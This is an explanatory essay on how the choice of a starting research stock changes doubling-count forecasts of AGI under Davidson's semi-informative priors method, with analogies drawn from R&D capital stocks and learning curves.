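# Choosing a starting point for counting doublings of cumulative AI research

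## Counting doublings of research effort, and why zero cannot be the start

Counting doublings of research effort is a way to forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. AGI here means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. The forecaster adds up all AI research to date in researcher-years (one researcher working for one year). Each doubling of that total counts as one more attempt at AGI, with a constant but unknown chance of success. Each doubling that passes without AGI is a failed attempt and lowers the estimate of that chance.

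The number of doublings depends on where the count starts. Reaching 1,024 researcher-years takes ten doublings from 1 researcher-year, about twenty from 0.001, and about thirty from a millionth. The count cannot start at zero, because doubling zero gives zero, and the number of doublings grows without limit as the starting amount approaches zero. If R is the cumulative effort up to some date and R0 is the initial effort from which counting starts, the number of doublings is log2(R/R0). Nobody recorded a value for R0 in 1956, so it has to be chosen, and every tenfold cut in it adds about 3.3 doublings.

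### The question behind the count

Tom Davidson gives the fullest treatment of the method in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Davidson imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956, when the Dartmouth conference took place and AI is usually said to have begun as a field. Once a year, this person receives a message giving the inputs to AI research (how many researchers, how much computing power) and confirming that AGI does not yet exist. Davidson asks what probability this person should give, at the start of 2021, to AGI by some later year.

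The isolated person may use common sense and the history of technology, but not evidence of what AI systems can do. They may consider, for example, that scientific fields have often reached very ambitious goals within decades, and that inventions that transform all of work and society are rare. In a summary post, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson calls this an outside view, a term from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and contrasts it with an inside view, in which the forecaster maps out the steps to AGI and estimates how long each will take. The outside view supplies a starting probability, which inside-view evidence can then raise or lower. In 1956, AI could still have turned out to be a passing fad, so the thought experiment gives the person some hindsight. In a footnote to the edition on Open Philanthropy's site, Davidson lets them know that AI became a serious field and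 kept AGI as a central aim.

Davidson's central estimate in 2021, averaged over several versions of the method, was about an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with a low of 1% and a high of 18%. Those figures are now out of date, and even in 2021 they left out the abilities of AI systems, but the reasoning behind them has not aged in the same way.

### Laplace's rule and the first year of AI

With so little to go on, the natural first tool is Laplace's rule of succession. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) state in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* that if all n instances of a phenomenon so far have shown some character, the probability that the next one will show it too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace's own example was the sunrise. Someone who knew only that the sun had risen on each of three days would assign a probability of 4/5 to it rising on a fourth. The rule assumes that the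 sun rises each day with some fixed probability, and that before the first day every value of this probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This gives the same result as starting with two imaginary observations, one success and one failure, which Davidson calls virtual observations.

If each calendar year counts as a trial, then after n years without AGI the rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of AGI in the next year. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures since 1956, so the chance for 2021 is 1/66. The chance of no AGI in the sixteen years to the end of 2036 is the product of the yearly chances of failure, 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, leaving 65/81, or about 80%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore about 20%.

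The rule behind the 20% estimate gives absurd results when applied in 1956. It would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of work and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and the rule doesn't account for this. The 64 failures since then lower the estimate, but because it started far too high, Davidson argues that 20% is also too high.

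Laplace's rule has a second fault, which matters more for counting doublings. Its result depends on the length chosen for a trial, even when nothing about AI changes. One-year trials give a 91% chance of AGI in the first decade, two-year trials give 83%, and one-month trials give 99%.

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but turns four of its implicit choices into adjustable inputs. The first is the trial, the unit of effort that counts as an attempt. The second is the start date, after which failure to build AGI counts as evidence (Davidson's term is "regime start-time"). The third is the first-trial probability, the chance of success on the first trial, which Laplace fixes at one half. The fourth is the number of virtual successes, which sets how strongly failures lower the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a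 research group that studies trends in AI, illustrates this last input with a starting chance of 1/100 per trial, followed by 100 failures. The estimate drops to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson favours values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1, as do all the calculations below. A forecast is "semi-informative" when the four inputs are set using common sense and historical comparisons.

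### Why a trial is a proportional increase

A forecaster who knows only the inputs cannot tell whether AGI takes ten thousand researcher-years or ten billion. Treating each researcher-year as a trial does not allow for that much uncertainty. In Davidson's framework, it puts almost all the probability of AGI into one or two orders of magnitude of effort, or about twenty years while the number of researchers grows exponentially. Proportional trials spread the probability over many orders of magnitude, because the step from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years counts as much as the step from a million to two million. Earlier support comes from *Areas of endeavour*, where Cotton-Barratt recalls an argument that the expected benefits of work on a problem of unknown difficulty should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources, so each doubling adds about the same benefit. Davidson also derives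 proportional trials from an economic model of research, which requires further assumptions.

If cumulative effort (R) grows at a constant rate, the same number of proportional trials occurs every year. At 11% a year, for example, R doubles about every 6.6 years. A faster-growing field doubles its cumulative effort more often, so it has more trials in the same time.

### Doublings or one-percent steps

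Davidson's preferred trial is a 1% increase in cumulative effort, rather than a doubling. Unlike the choice between two-year and one-month trials under Laplace's rule, this choice hardly affects the forecast, provided the chance of success per trial shrinks along with the trial.

Suppose the first doubling has a 1 in 20 chance of producing AGI, which corresponds to one virtual success and 19 virtual failures. Suppose also that ten doublings have failed since the start date and that two more lie between now and the target year. The next doubling then has a 1/30 chance of success, so it fails with probability 29/30. If it fails, the one after that fails with probability 30/31. Both fail with probability 29/31, so the chance of AGI by the target year is 2/31, or about 6.5%.

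Each doubling can also be divided into about 70 increases of 1%. The first step then gets a chance of 1 in 1,400 instead of 1 in 20, and there have been 700 failures, with 140 steps ahead. The same cancellation gives 140/(1,399 + 700 + 140), or 6.3%. Using 70 times as many trials changes the forecast by about a fifth of a percentage point. There are more failures, but each one is weaker evidence because a single 1% step had little chance of success. Laplace's rule goes wrong here because it gives the first trial a chance of one half, however small the trial is.

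According to a footnote on Open Philanthropy's page, two trial sizes give the same forecast to two significant figures if each leaves more than five trials before the forecast date and more than five after it. Trials of a whole doubling do not meet this condition when only two doublings lie ahead, which explains the small gap in the example. Davidson's calculations use steps of 0.01%, and smaller steps would not change the results.

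In a comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, one reader objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" as a clear-cut thing, let alone to give it a probability. If the worry is about the size of trials, it has an answer, since the steps can be as small as one likes and no particular one of them matters. The objection to the word "first" is harder to dismiss, because even infinitely fine steps have to start from some amount of research.

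### The forecast formula

As the steps get smaller, the calculation settles into a simple form:

chance of AGI by the target year = m/(b + n + m)

Here m is the number of doublings the forecaster expects between the day of the forecast and the target year. The number of past doublings, n, covers the period from the start date to the day of the forecast, and all of them are failures. The initial difficulty, b, is one divided by the initial chance per doubling, so a 5% chance makes b 20. It is also the median number of doublings that someone at the start date would expect AGI to take, because the formula gives exactly one half when n = 0 and m = b. None of the three has to be a whole number. The formula holds for one virtual success, and other numbers of virtual successes need a slightly longer formula.

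For example, a field that began with 1 researcher-year behind it and has since added 1,023 has a total of 1,024. If the forecaster expects another 3,072 by the target year, the total would reach 4,096, so n is 10 and m is 2. With b at 20, the chance of AGI by the target year is 2/(20 + 10 + 2), or about 6.3%. The 5% behind this b is a round number, but Davidson's central inputs imply a similar figure, about 6% for each doubling at the start.

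The formula describes a forecaster's uncertainty, and using it doesn't require believing that research is a series of lottery draws. Davidson concedes that this picture is false and suggests another reading, in which the inputs determine a probability distribution over how much research AGI will need. R0 is still necessary on that reading because it marks the lower end of the distribution.

### What a smaller start does to the forecast

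In the worked example, the initial effort, R0, was 1 researcher-year. Suppose we change only R0 and keep the 1,023 researcher-years done since then, the 3,072 still to come, and b = 20.

| Initial effort R0 (researcher-years) | Past doublings n | Future doublings m | Chance of AGI by the target year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 6.3% |
| 0.001 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 4.8% |
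| 0.000001 | 29.9 | 2.0 | 3.9% |
| 0 | infinite | 2.0 | 0% |

Almost all of the change comes through n. The initial effort, R0, is also included in the totals for today and the target year, so it affects m too, but an R0 of 1 or less is negligible next to a thousand researcher-years. Only a large R0, like the 100 in the top row, visibly changes m.

The extra failures all come from the beginning of the field. Suppose ten people worked on AI in its first year. If the count starts at 1 researcher-year, that year brings the total to 11, which is 3.5 doublings. If it starts at 0.001, the total reaches about 10, which is 13.3 doublings, and if it starts at a millionth, the year contains 23 doublings. The thousand or so researcher-years that followed add between six and seven doublings in every case. Choosing a tiny R0 therefore only divides the field's first months into more failed attempts, each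 of which the formula weights as heavily as the most recent doubling, and adds no evidence from the decades of work since.

The formula also contains b and n only as a sum. Davidson illustrates this with two observers, one who starts with a chance of 1 in 10 and sees ten failures, and another who starts with 1 in 20 and has seen none. They now have the same estimate and will update it in the same way on new evidence. Cutting R0 by a factor of about a thousand adds ten doublings to n, which has the same effect as raising b from 20 to 30, so a value for b means little without the value of R0 used with it.

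If R0 = 0, infinitely many doublings have already passed without AGI, so the method gives zero chance of AGI by any target year, no matter how much research lies ahead. Viewed from the start date, the method instead makes early AGI far too likely. With b at 20, someone who starts counting from a thousandth of a researcher-year must give a 33% chance that AGI arrives before the first full researcher-year of work is over. Starting from a millionth raises the chance to 50%, the same absurd figure that Laplace's rule gives for the first year, and the chance approaches certainty as R0 shrinks further. The same obstacle arises in a Global Priorities Project essay on problems of unknown difficulty. Belief about how hard a problem is may be roughly flat on a logarithmic scale over some range, but it cannot be flat everywhere, because then it would not be a probability distribution. The essay's remedy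 is to estimate a plausible range of difficulty and spread belief evenly across that range only.

Davidson argues in a footnote on Open Philanthropy's page that proportional trials would imply "an infinite probability" of AGI in the first researcher-year only if nobody had done relevant research before 1956. Davidson assumes that a small number of researcher-years had already taken place by then.

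## Putting a number on the initial effort

Davidson gives no figure for the research done before 1956, so a forecaster has to supply one. The simplest convention is to start from one researcher-year. Another is to start from the work of the field's first year, which is 10 researcher-years for a field of ten people. A third is to calculate how much earlier work there would have been if the field had always grown at its present rate. For the same ten people and growth of 11% a year, that gives 96 researcher-years. A forecaster can also credit AI with research in older fields such as logic and statistics, and start from a larger round number such as 1,000.

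### The running example

Suppose ten people were doing AI research in 1956 and their number grows by 11% a year until 2036. Davidson also assumes 11% growth up to 2036, based on recent data. The count starts at the end of 1956, so 64 years pass before the forecast at the end of 2020, and another 16 before the target date at the end of 2036.

The field grows during each year as well as between years, so the work done in the first t years is

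work = 95.8 × (1.11^t − 1) researcher-years

where 95.8 is 10 divided by 0.1044, the natural logarithm of 1.11. The first year comes to 10.5 researcher-years, slightly more than 10 because the field grows in the course of it. After 64 years 1.11^t is about 796, and the work comes to 76,100 researcher-years. After 80 years 1.11^t is about 4,225, and the work comes to 405,000.

Adding the initial effort, R0, to each total gives n = log2((R0 + 76,100)/R0) past doublings and m = log2((R0 + 405,000)/(R0 + 76,100)) future doublings. With R0 = 1, n is log2(76,101), or 16.2, and m is log2(405,001/76,101), or 2.4.

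| Initial effort R0 (researcher-years) | Time taken by the first doubling | Doublings in the first year | Past doublings n, to the end of 2020 | Date by which half of these are over | Future doublings m, to the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 weeks | 3.5 | 16.2 | end of 1969 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 11 months | 1.0 | 12.9 | start of 1979 | 2.4 |
| 96 | 6.6 years | 0.15 | 9.6 | end of 1988 | 2.4 |
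| 1,000 | 23 years | 0.015 | 6.3 | early 1999 | 2.4 |

The number of past doublings differs by almost ten between the top and bottom rows. The number of future doublings stays at 2.4 even with an initial stock of 1,000 researcher-years, which is only about 1% of the total by 2020.

The row for R0 = 1 shows how heavily a count can weight early work. Half of its doublings occur by the end of 1969, when the field had fewer than 40 researchers and had done about 275 researcher-years of work, 0.4% of its total by 2020.

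### One researcher-year or one year's work

One researcher-year is a simple choice, and nobody can accuse the forecaster of picking it to get a particular answer. It is also close to the size of the Dartmouth conference, which is usually treated as the start of the field. The conference proposal asked for ten people to work for two months, which is less than two researcher-years.

Davidson does something similar in a separate calculation, which counts increases in the computing power behind the largest AI system instead of researcher-years, starting from what one dollar would have bought in 1956. Davidson concedes that the dollar is arbitrary but argues that changing it by a couple of orders of magnitude matters little, because the computing power has grown by more than 15 orders of magnitude since then. Fifteen orders of magnitude are about 50 doublings, and starting from 100 dollars would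 remove fewer than 7 of them. The same argument is much weaker for researcher-years, because starting from 100 researcher-years instead of 1 also removes between 6 and 7 doublings, but from a total of only 16.

A more basic objection is that the size of "one" depends on the unit. A forecaster who counted in researcher-months and started from one researcher-month would count 3.6 more doublings over the same history. A broader definition of "researcher" that made the headcount twice as large in each year from 1956 to 2020 would also add one doubling to a count that starts from 1.

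Starting from the first year's work avoids the problem with definitions, because a broader definition doubles R0 along with everything else. It also ties R0 to work that was actually done. But the choice of a year is still arbitrary, and starting from the first month's work would again add 3.6 doublings. The convention also treats the people of 1956 as if they had only their own work that year to build on. As a result, ten researchers double the world's AI research in 11 months, while the example's 8,000 researchers in 2020 need more than six years.

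### Extrapolating the field backwards

Suppose instead that the headcount had always grown at the same rate, before 1956 as well as after. If the field has r researchers at the start date and grows at a continuous rate g, it had r × e^(−gs) researchers s years earlier. Adding up the work of all those earlier years gives

R0 = ∫ r × e^(−gs) ds, from s = 0 to infinity, = r/g

The sum is finite even though it has no first year, because the headcount shrinks fast enough going back in time that the distant past adds almost nothing. It equals r/g, which is the work the present staff would do in 1/g years, where g is the natural logarithm of one plus the annual growth rate. If growth is 11% a year, g is 0.1044, so a present staff of ten implies 96 researcher-years of past work, or 9.6 years at the present headcount. At 4.3% a year, g is 0.0421 and the total for the same staff is 238 researcher-years,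 or nearly 24 years of work.

Davidson's calculation includes this stock implicitly. In the appendix that derives proportional trials from an economic model of research, cumulative effort is the integral of the headcount from minus infinity. In a footnote, Davidson assumes that headcount and cumulative effort grow at the same rate at the start date, which he describes as a standard assumption in economics. Under constant growth, this is true only if R0 = r/g. If the stock is smaller, cumulative effort at first grows faster than the headcount, increasing more than elevenfold in the first year if R0 is 1. If the stock is larger, cumulative effort at first grows more slowly than the headcount, by about 1% in the first year if R0 is 1,000.

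Unlike the two simpler conventions, setting R0 to the extrapolated stock, r/g, makes the number of doublings independent of the field's initial headcount and the unit of effort. Cumulative effort at every later date is then the headcount at that date divided by g, so over 64 years it grows by a factor of 1.11^64, whatever r was. A field that began with 10 people and a field that began with 100 have both gone through 9.6 doublings, whether the forecaster works in researcher-years or researcher-months.

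The drawback is that the count now depends on the assumed growth rate. The 4.3% above is the average growth in the effective number of researchers in US research and development (R&D) from 1930 to 2014, which Davidson uses as the benchmark for a typical field. If AI research effort grew at 4.3% before 1956 and 11% from then on, the initial stock is 238 and the count falls from 9.6 doublings to 8.3. If it grew at 4.3% throughout, the count is only 3.9.

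The extrapolation also counts researchers from before 1940, when, as Davidson remarks elsewhere, there were no AI researchers and no digital computers. At 11% growth, ten people in 1956 imply one person in about 1935 and a fraction of a person before that, and 16 of the 96 researcher-years fall before 1940. At 4.3% growth, 116 of the 238 researcher-years fall before 1940. So at least part of the stock has to represent useful work in other fields, and r/g does not measure how much of that work there was.

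### The same problem in economics

Economists have long faced this problem when measuring capital, such as a country's buildings and machines or a firm's accumulated research, because their records begin after some of the spending has already happened. They usually use the perpetual inventory method, which takes last year's stock, subtracts depreciation and adds this year's spending, but the method needs a starting stock. In a survey of research on the returns to R&D, Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009) describe the common solution, which is to divide the first recorded year of spending by the sum of the depreciation rate and the growth rate. The OECD manual *Measuring Capital* (2009) derives the same formula by adding up past investment under constant growth.

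With zero depreciation, the formula is again r/g. For ten researchers and 11% growth, that is 10/0.11, or 91 researcher-years, at the beginning of the first year. *Measuring Capital and Multi-factor Productivity* (Pionnier, Zinni and Baret, 2024) gives a version for the end of the year, which yields 101. The running example's figure of 96 lies between the two because it treats growth as continuous.

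Economists have no settled way of choosing the growth rate either. According to Hall and colleagues, some use the growth of R&D spending in the years after the records begin, some use the growth of output or physical capital, and some assume a notional 3% or 5%. Bitzer and Stephan (2002), in *A Schumpeter-inspired Approach to the Construction of R&D Capital Stocks*, assume 2.5% back to minus infinity for industries in 12 countries. The OECD suggests using the long-run growth of GDP or a trend line through the logarithm of investment. *Aggregate Capital Stock Estimations* (2017) also takes the first year's investment from the trend line instead of the records, so that one unusual year cannot distort the whole stock. The figure of ten researchers for 1956 also comes from a single year and could cause the same distortion.

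In R&D studies the choice usually causes little error, because most researchers assume that knowledge depreciates quickly, at 15% a year. At that rate, raising the assumed growth from 3% to 5% lowers the initial stock by 10%. Without depreciation, as in Davidson's cumulative effort, the same change lowers it by 40%. Depreciation also shrinks any remaining error over time. In *Productivity and R&D at the Firm Level*, a study of large US companies that first appeared in 1984, Griliches and Mairesse (1998) set a starting stock for 1958 using "somewhat arbitrary assumptions whose impact vanishes by 1966". They found that other initial conditions made little difference to their results.

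The formula can be much less accurate for long-lived assets. Pionnier and colleagues tested it on US data going back to 1901 by treating the records as if they began later. They estimated growth from the first 20 years of each shortened series and compared the resulting stocks with the official ones. With records starting in 1995, the formula made the initial stock of buildings and other structures 26 times too large, and the stock was still 16 times too large in 2005. Growth in the short series was far below the true long-run average, so the formula greatly overestimated past construction. For R&D, the initial error was only about 10%, and it had disappeared by 2005. Research effort that never depreciates has the same problem as buildings, or a worse one. Pionnier and colleagues advise extending the historical records as far as possible before assuming constant growth.

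Errors in the initial stock are also a lasting problem for a forecaster who counts doublings, but not for an economist. The forecaster needs the ratio of today's stock to the initial one, so if R0 is too small by a factor of eight, the count is three doublings too high in 2020 and will still be three too high in 2100. An economist wants the size of today's stock, and the OECD can fairly say that errors in a starting estimate matter less for that purpose as the starting date recedes. In the running example, moving R0 from 1 to 1,000 raises the 2020 total by just over 1%.

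Bitzer and Stephan object to depreciating research effort at a fixed annual rate because it implies that if all R&D stopped, humanity would eventually return to the Stone Age. They argue that knowledge becomes obsolete when new knowledge displaces it, and they model depreciation that way. Under steady growth, the choice between these methods doesn't change the doubling count. According to the OECD manual, the stock then grows at the same rate as investment, whatever the rate of depreciation. A 15% rate would shrink the extrapolated stock of 1956 from 91 researcher-years to 38, but it would shrink every later stock in the same proportion, so the count would stay at 9.6. The same holds for Bitzer and Stephan's scheme, because each part of their sum grows at the common rate.

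### A larger stock

One reason to start from 1,000 researcher-years or more is that the people at Dartmouth could draw on decades of work by others. A large initial stock also removes many early failures, but it can remove too many. With R0 = 1,000, the first doubling is not complete until 1980, so a quarter of a century of AI research counts as less than one failed attempt.

The method also sets no upper limit on the estimate of initial effort. It allows an estimate of 10,000 researcher-years, for example, which gives 3.1 doublings by 2020. A forecaster who includes older fields in the initial stock should presumably also add the work done in those fields since 1956 to the later totals. Including them only at the start increases the denominator but barely changes the numerator, which biases the count downwards.

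### What the headcount data can support

The figure of ten researchers in 1956 is Davidson's assumption, not a count. It matches the Dartmouth proposal, but that was a plan for a summer meeting, and it leaves out anyone who did similar work elsewhere.

Better data exist for later decades. Davidson found no source that directly reports the growth in the number of AI researchers, so he inferred it from conference attendance, publications and headcounts at single dates. These suggest that the number grew by between 3% and 21% a year. Attendance at the largest conferences grew by 21% a year between 2011 and 2018. OECD figures show AI publications growing by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019, but by only 3% a year in the last ten years. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an unpublished article, put the growth in researchers between 3% and 12% a year. Davidson prefers the 2019 edition of the AI Index, an annual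 report from Stanford University, in which peer-reviewed AI papers rose from 10,319 to 88,429 in twenty years, or 11.4% a year. The running example's 11% comes from this figure. Even the OECD series begins 24 years after the field did, so applying any of these rates to the 1950s and 1960s is guesswork.

The headcounts allow a rough check. One source in Davidson's list counts 22,400 researchers who published in 2019, and a study by the Chinese technology company Tencent put the number at 200,000 in 2017. If there were ten researchers in 1956, these figures imply average growth of 13% and 17% a year. Neither end of the 3% to 21% range can be the average since 1956, because a field of ten people growing at 3% a year would have reached 66 by 2020, and at 21% it would have reached two million.

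Growth of 11% gives about 8,000 researchers in 2020, roughly a third of the estimate based on the count of published researchers. A forecaster could close the gap by raising the growth rate to 13%, which brings the number of past doublings to 11.3 under the backward extrapolation. Or the forecaster could keep the 11% and suppose that the field began with 31 people, which leaves the number of doublings at 9.6. So the early headcount does affect the extrapolation when it is used to work out the growth rate, although it seemed not to matter.

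How much an error in the 1956 figure matters depends on how the forecaster uses it. Under the convention that starts from the first year's work, if there were really 20 researchers in 1956 instead of 10 and later work was unchanged, R0 doubles and the count drops from 12.9 to 11.9. If the records miss half of the researchers active in 2020, correcting this adds about 7,600 researcher-years to the total but only 0.14 to the count. Overlooking ten people in 1956 therefore changes the count about seven times as much as overlooking 7,600 in 2020. The records would have to have missed 76,000 researcher-years after 1956 to offset the error from those ten people.

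If the forecaster derives the growth rate from two headcounts and then extrapolates backwards, the same percentage error in either headcount has the same effect, and an error of a factor of two changes the count by one doubling. But an error of that size is easier to make in the early headcount, where it means overlooking ten people, than in the recent one, where it means overlooking thousands who publish papers and attend conferences. Fixing R0 at 1 removes this sensitivity, since ten extra people in the first year hardly change the total by 2020, but it does so only by ignoring the evidence about 1956.

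### Signs of a bad baseline

Some starting points can be recognized as implausible without any data on AI. The clearest sign is several doublings in one year. When a field grows steadily, proportional trials are supposed to arrive at a constant rate, but with R0 = 1 the first year contains 3.5 doublings and 2020 contains 0.15. A count that depends heavily on a handful of people is just as suspicious. With R0 = 1, half of the 16.2 doublings had occurred by 1969, when the field had fewer than 40 researchers. Some of this imbalance comes from proportional counting itself. Even with R0 = 96, the first half of the doublings covers only 3.4% of the work done between 1956 and 2020, and with R0 = 1 the share is about a tenth of that.

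Any proposed figure should also pass two checks. The number of doublings should not change when the forecaster switches from researcher-years to researcher-months, and the first doubling should not take so long that decades of serious work add little to the count.

The choice of limits is a matter of judgment, but even loose ones narrow the range of starting points. Suppose a forecaster allows at most half a doubling in the first year and at most ten years for the first doubling. In the running example, the first condition requires an initial effort of at least 25 researcher-years, and the second requires at most 176. The number of past doublings is then between 8.8 and 11.6, compared with 6.3 to 16.2 under the four conventions.

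## Research inherited from before the field began

The people who met at Dartmouth in 1956 already had symbolic logic, statistics and digital computers to work with. Davidson uses earlier work of this kind to explain why the first researcher-year after 1956 was not an infinite proportional increase. He reasons, in a footnote on Open Philanthropy's page, that AI technology was already growing at a steady rate by then, and that steady growth requires a starting level above zero. Epoch AI's explainer likewise treats the start date as the point when failures begin to count, not when AI technology first rose above zero.

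The first AI system ever trained was also an infinite increase in the computing power used. Davidson handles this case differently, arguing that one dollar's worth of computing at 1956 prices could not have produced AGI, so only increases above that amount had any chance of doing so.

One could say the same of one researcher-year or a thousand, so it would not determine R0. The forecaster needs to know how much research the field inherited, and the economic model behind the count at least defines what to measure.

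### The model behind proportional trials

The model comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Davidson applies it to AI as

dA/dt = δ × r × A^φ

where A is the level of AI technology, r is the number of AI researchers and δ is a positive constant. If φ is above zero, earlier progress makes later research more productive. If it is below zero, earlier progress makes later research less productive, perhaps because the easy ideas have gone. Davidson requires φ to be less than 1. Otherwise a growing number of researchers would have made technology grow faster and faster, whereas in the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially and technology grew at a roughly constant rate.

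Dividing both sides by A^φ puts the technology on the left and the research on the right. In an appendix on Open Philanthropy's page, Davidson then integrates from the infinite past up to a given date, which gives

A^(1−φ)/(1−φ) = δR

and therefore

A = [(1−φ)δR]^(1/(1−φ))

Technology is proportional to a power of R, cumulative research effort. If φ is 0.5, the power is 2, and 1% more research brings 2.01% more technology. The last step is to assume that every 1% increase in technology is equally likely to produce AGI. Every 1% increase in R is then equally likely to produce it as well.

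The problem with starting from zero comes from this last assumption. Davidson also considers giving each equal absolute increase in technology the same chance of producing AGI. The rise from zero to the 1956 level would then contain a finite number of trials. But each successive 1% increase would be more likely than the last to produce AGI, and Davidson doubts that major breakthroughs become more frequent like this.

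The integral also implicitly assumes that the level of technology was zero in the infinite past and that the researchers in r produced all later technology, because its result has no term for technology that already existed at the lower limit. A nineteenth-century logician whose work proved useful to AI must therefore either count as an AI researcher or be left out of the equation.

### Starting the integral in 1956

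Suppose instead that the integral begins at the start date, when technology already stood at some level A0 above zero. If W is the research done since then, the result is

A^(1−φ) = A0^(1−φ) + (1−φ)δW

Dividing by (1−φ)δ turns the right-hand side into R0 + W, where

R0 = A0^(1−φ)/((1−φ)δ)

Technology is now proportional to a power of R0 + W, so we count doublings of this sum. R0 is the research it would have taken to reach the starting level from nothing under the same equation, whether or not anyone actually did that research. For example, a theorem borrowed from logic counts as the number of researcher-years AI researchers would have needed to replace it. R0 is finite only because φ is below 1. If φ were 1, no finite amount of research could raise technology from zero.

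If φ = 0.5, A0 = 1, and ten researchers initially improve technology at 20% a year, the first equation becomes 0.2 = δ × 10. So δ is 0.02 and R0 is 1/(0.5 × 0.02), or 100 researcher-years. Another 300 researcher-years bring the sum to 400, which is two doublings, and technology rises from 1 to 16. A forecaster who started from 1 researcher-year would count 8.2 doublings over the same period, which in this model would mean that technology improved about 90,000-fold.

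In general, R0 = r/((1−φ) × a), where r is the number of researchers and a is the growth rate of technology, both at the start date. If technology and the headcount are both growing steadily, this reduces to r/g, the backward extrapolation that gave 96 researcher-years. The table shows R0 for ten researchers without assuming steady growth, with the running example's past doublings to the end of 2020 in brackets.

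| Growth rate of AI technology at the start | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0 | φ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 400 (7.6) | 200 (8.6) | 100 (9.6) |
| 20% a year | 100 (9.6) | 50 (10.6) | 25 (11.6) |
| 100% a year | 20 (11.9) | 10 (12.9) | 5 (13.9) |

The original equation contains only the current level of technology and the current number of researchers, with no stock of past research. With yearly records of both, an economist could estimate φ and δ directly and then calculate R0. Nobody kept an index of AI technology in the 1950s, so for AI this is only a thought experiment, but it shows which features of an index would matter. Squaring the index would leave R0 unchanged, because it would double the index's growth rate and halve 1−φ.

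Moving the zero of the index changes R0. Suppose a forecaster decides that half of the 1956 level was general mathematics, not AI technology, and subtracts it. The same yearly advance is now 40% growth instead of 20%, and with φ still at 0.5, R0 falls from 100 to 50. Choosing R0 therefore includes deciding what counts as having no AI technology.

The model also treats ten researchers working at once as ten times as productive as one. Davidson notes that one could raise r to a power below 1 to allow for duplicated effort, but leaves this out because it would slow AI and the typical research field used for comparison in the same way. The adjustment does make a large difference to a count with a fixed chance per doubling. With a power of 0.5, the ten researchers of 1956 count as about 3 and the 8,000 of 2020 as about 89. Early work then counts for more relative to later work, and under steady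 growth the 9.6 past doublings become 4.8.

### Prior experience in learning curves

Manufacturers meet the same problem when they forecast costs. Since a 1936 study of aircraft by T. P. Wright, many have used learning curves, in which each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by a fixed percentage. On an "80% curve", for example, the cut is 20%. A firm that has already built similar aircraft does not start from zero, however, and the Stanford Research Institute proposed adding a constant, B, to its output:

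cost of unit x = a × (B + x)^(−c)

*An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967), a US Air Force thesis, defines B as the number of units a new producer would have to complete to match an experienced production line's performance on its first unit. If cost is the inverse of technology, this is the previous section's equation, with aircraft in place of researcher-years and B in place of R0.

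On an 80% curve with no prior experience, the second aircraft costs 20% less than the first. With B = 10, the second costs only 3% less, and the saving does not reach 20% until the twelfth.

An estimator who overlooks B will conclude that the firm learns slowly. If B is really 10 and the estimator draws an ordinary learning curve through the costs of the first and twentieth aircraft, the result will look like a 93% curve and overestimate the cost of the two-hundredth aircraft by 46%. Overlooking inherited research similarly makes a count of doublings too pessimistic, because it adds failures that never took place.

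Crediting too much prior experience causes the opposite error. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) studied 51 products and technologies whose records mostly began after production did. They write that this problem has no perfect solution, and they estimate the earlier output with the formula economists use for an initial R&D stock, without depreciation. The correction is very large when production grows slowly. Milk production in their data grew by 0.8% a year, so the formula adds about 125 years of output at the initial level.

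Milk production over 78 years amounts to less than one doubling when counted from that larger stock, and each doubling appears to improve productivity sixfold. If the count starts from the first recorded year's output alone, the same history contains nearly seven doublings, each improving productivity by about a quarter. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the correction explains milk's extreme result and may not be meaningful for every product. They had to drop electric ranges because production had not grown, so the formula would have divided by zero.

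Such errors do less harm to a cost forecast than these figures suggest. Lafond and colleagues show that when cumulative output grows at a constant rate, a learning curve gives the same forecast as a simple exponential trend in costs. A stock that is too large makes each doubling seem more valuable but also makes doublings rarer, and the two effects cancel. They cancel only if the forecaster can re-estimate the value of a doubling from a record of falling costs. A forecaster of AGI has only a record of failures, so nothing in the data offsets a bad choice of R0.

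Even with cost records, B was hard to estimate. Colasuonno cites one author who reported that the Stanford Research Institute had stopped using its own formula because correct values of B were difficult to determine, and another who found that the formula fitted few data sets better than an ordinary learning curve did. Other authors of the time claimed that the formula was widely used.

Slow early improvement has more than one possible cause. *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* (Johnstone, 2022) lists carelessness about designating the first unit among five perils for cost estimators. It also describes how military aircraft programmes usually improve slowly at first, which it explains by unfinished designs, late parts and rework rather than inherited skill. An estimator who saw only the costs could mistake the effect of these problems for a large B.

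Some programmes improve quickly from the start, usually because the first unit was exceptionally expensive. Johnstone gives the example of the B-58, the first supersonic bomber, which relied heavily on bonded honeycomb panels that its makers struggled to produce and install. One would expect this pattern where little earlier experience carried over.

### Which earlier work counts

Because R0 measures replacement effort, it does not include all the effort that historically went into older fields. The Logic Theorist, a program that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw developed in 1955 and 1956, proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, which took Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell about ten years, or roughly 20 researcher-years. But the program used only the elementary logic near the beginning of the book, so replacing what it borrowed would have taken a fraction of that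 time. Similarly, the model neurons that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943 were simple on-off units that used very little of what anatomists knew about the brain.

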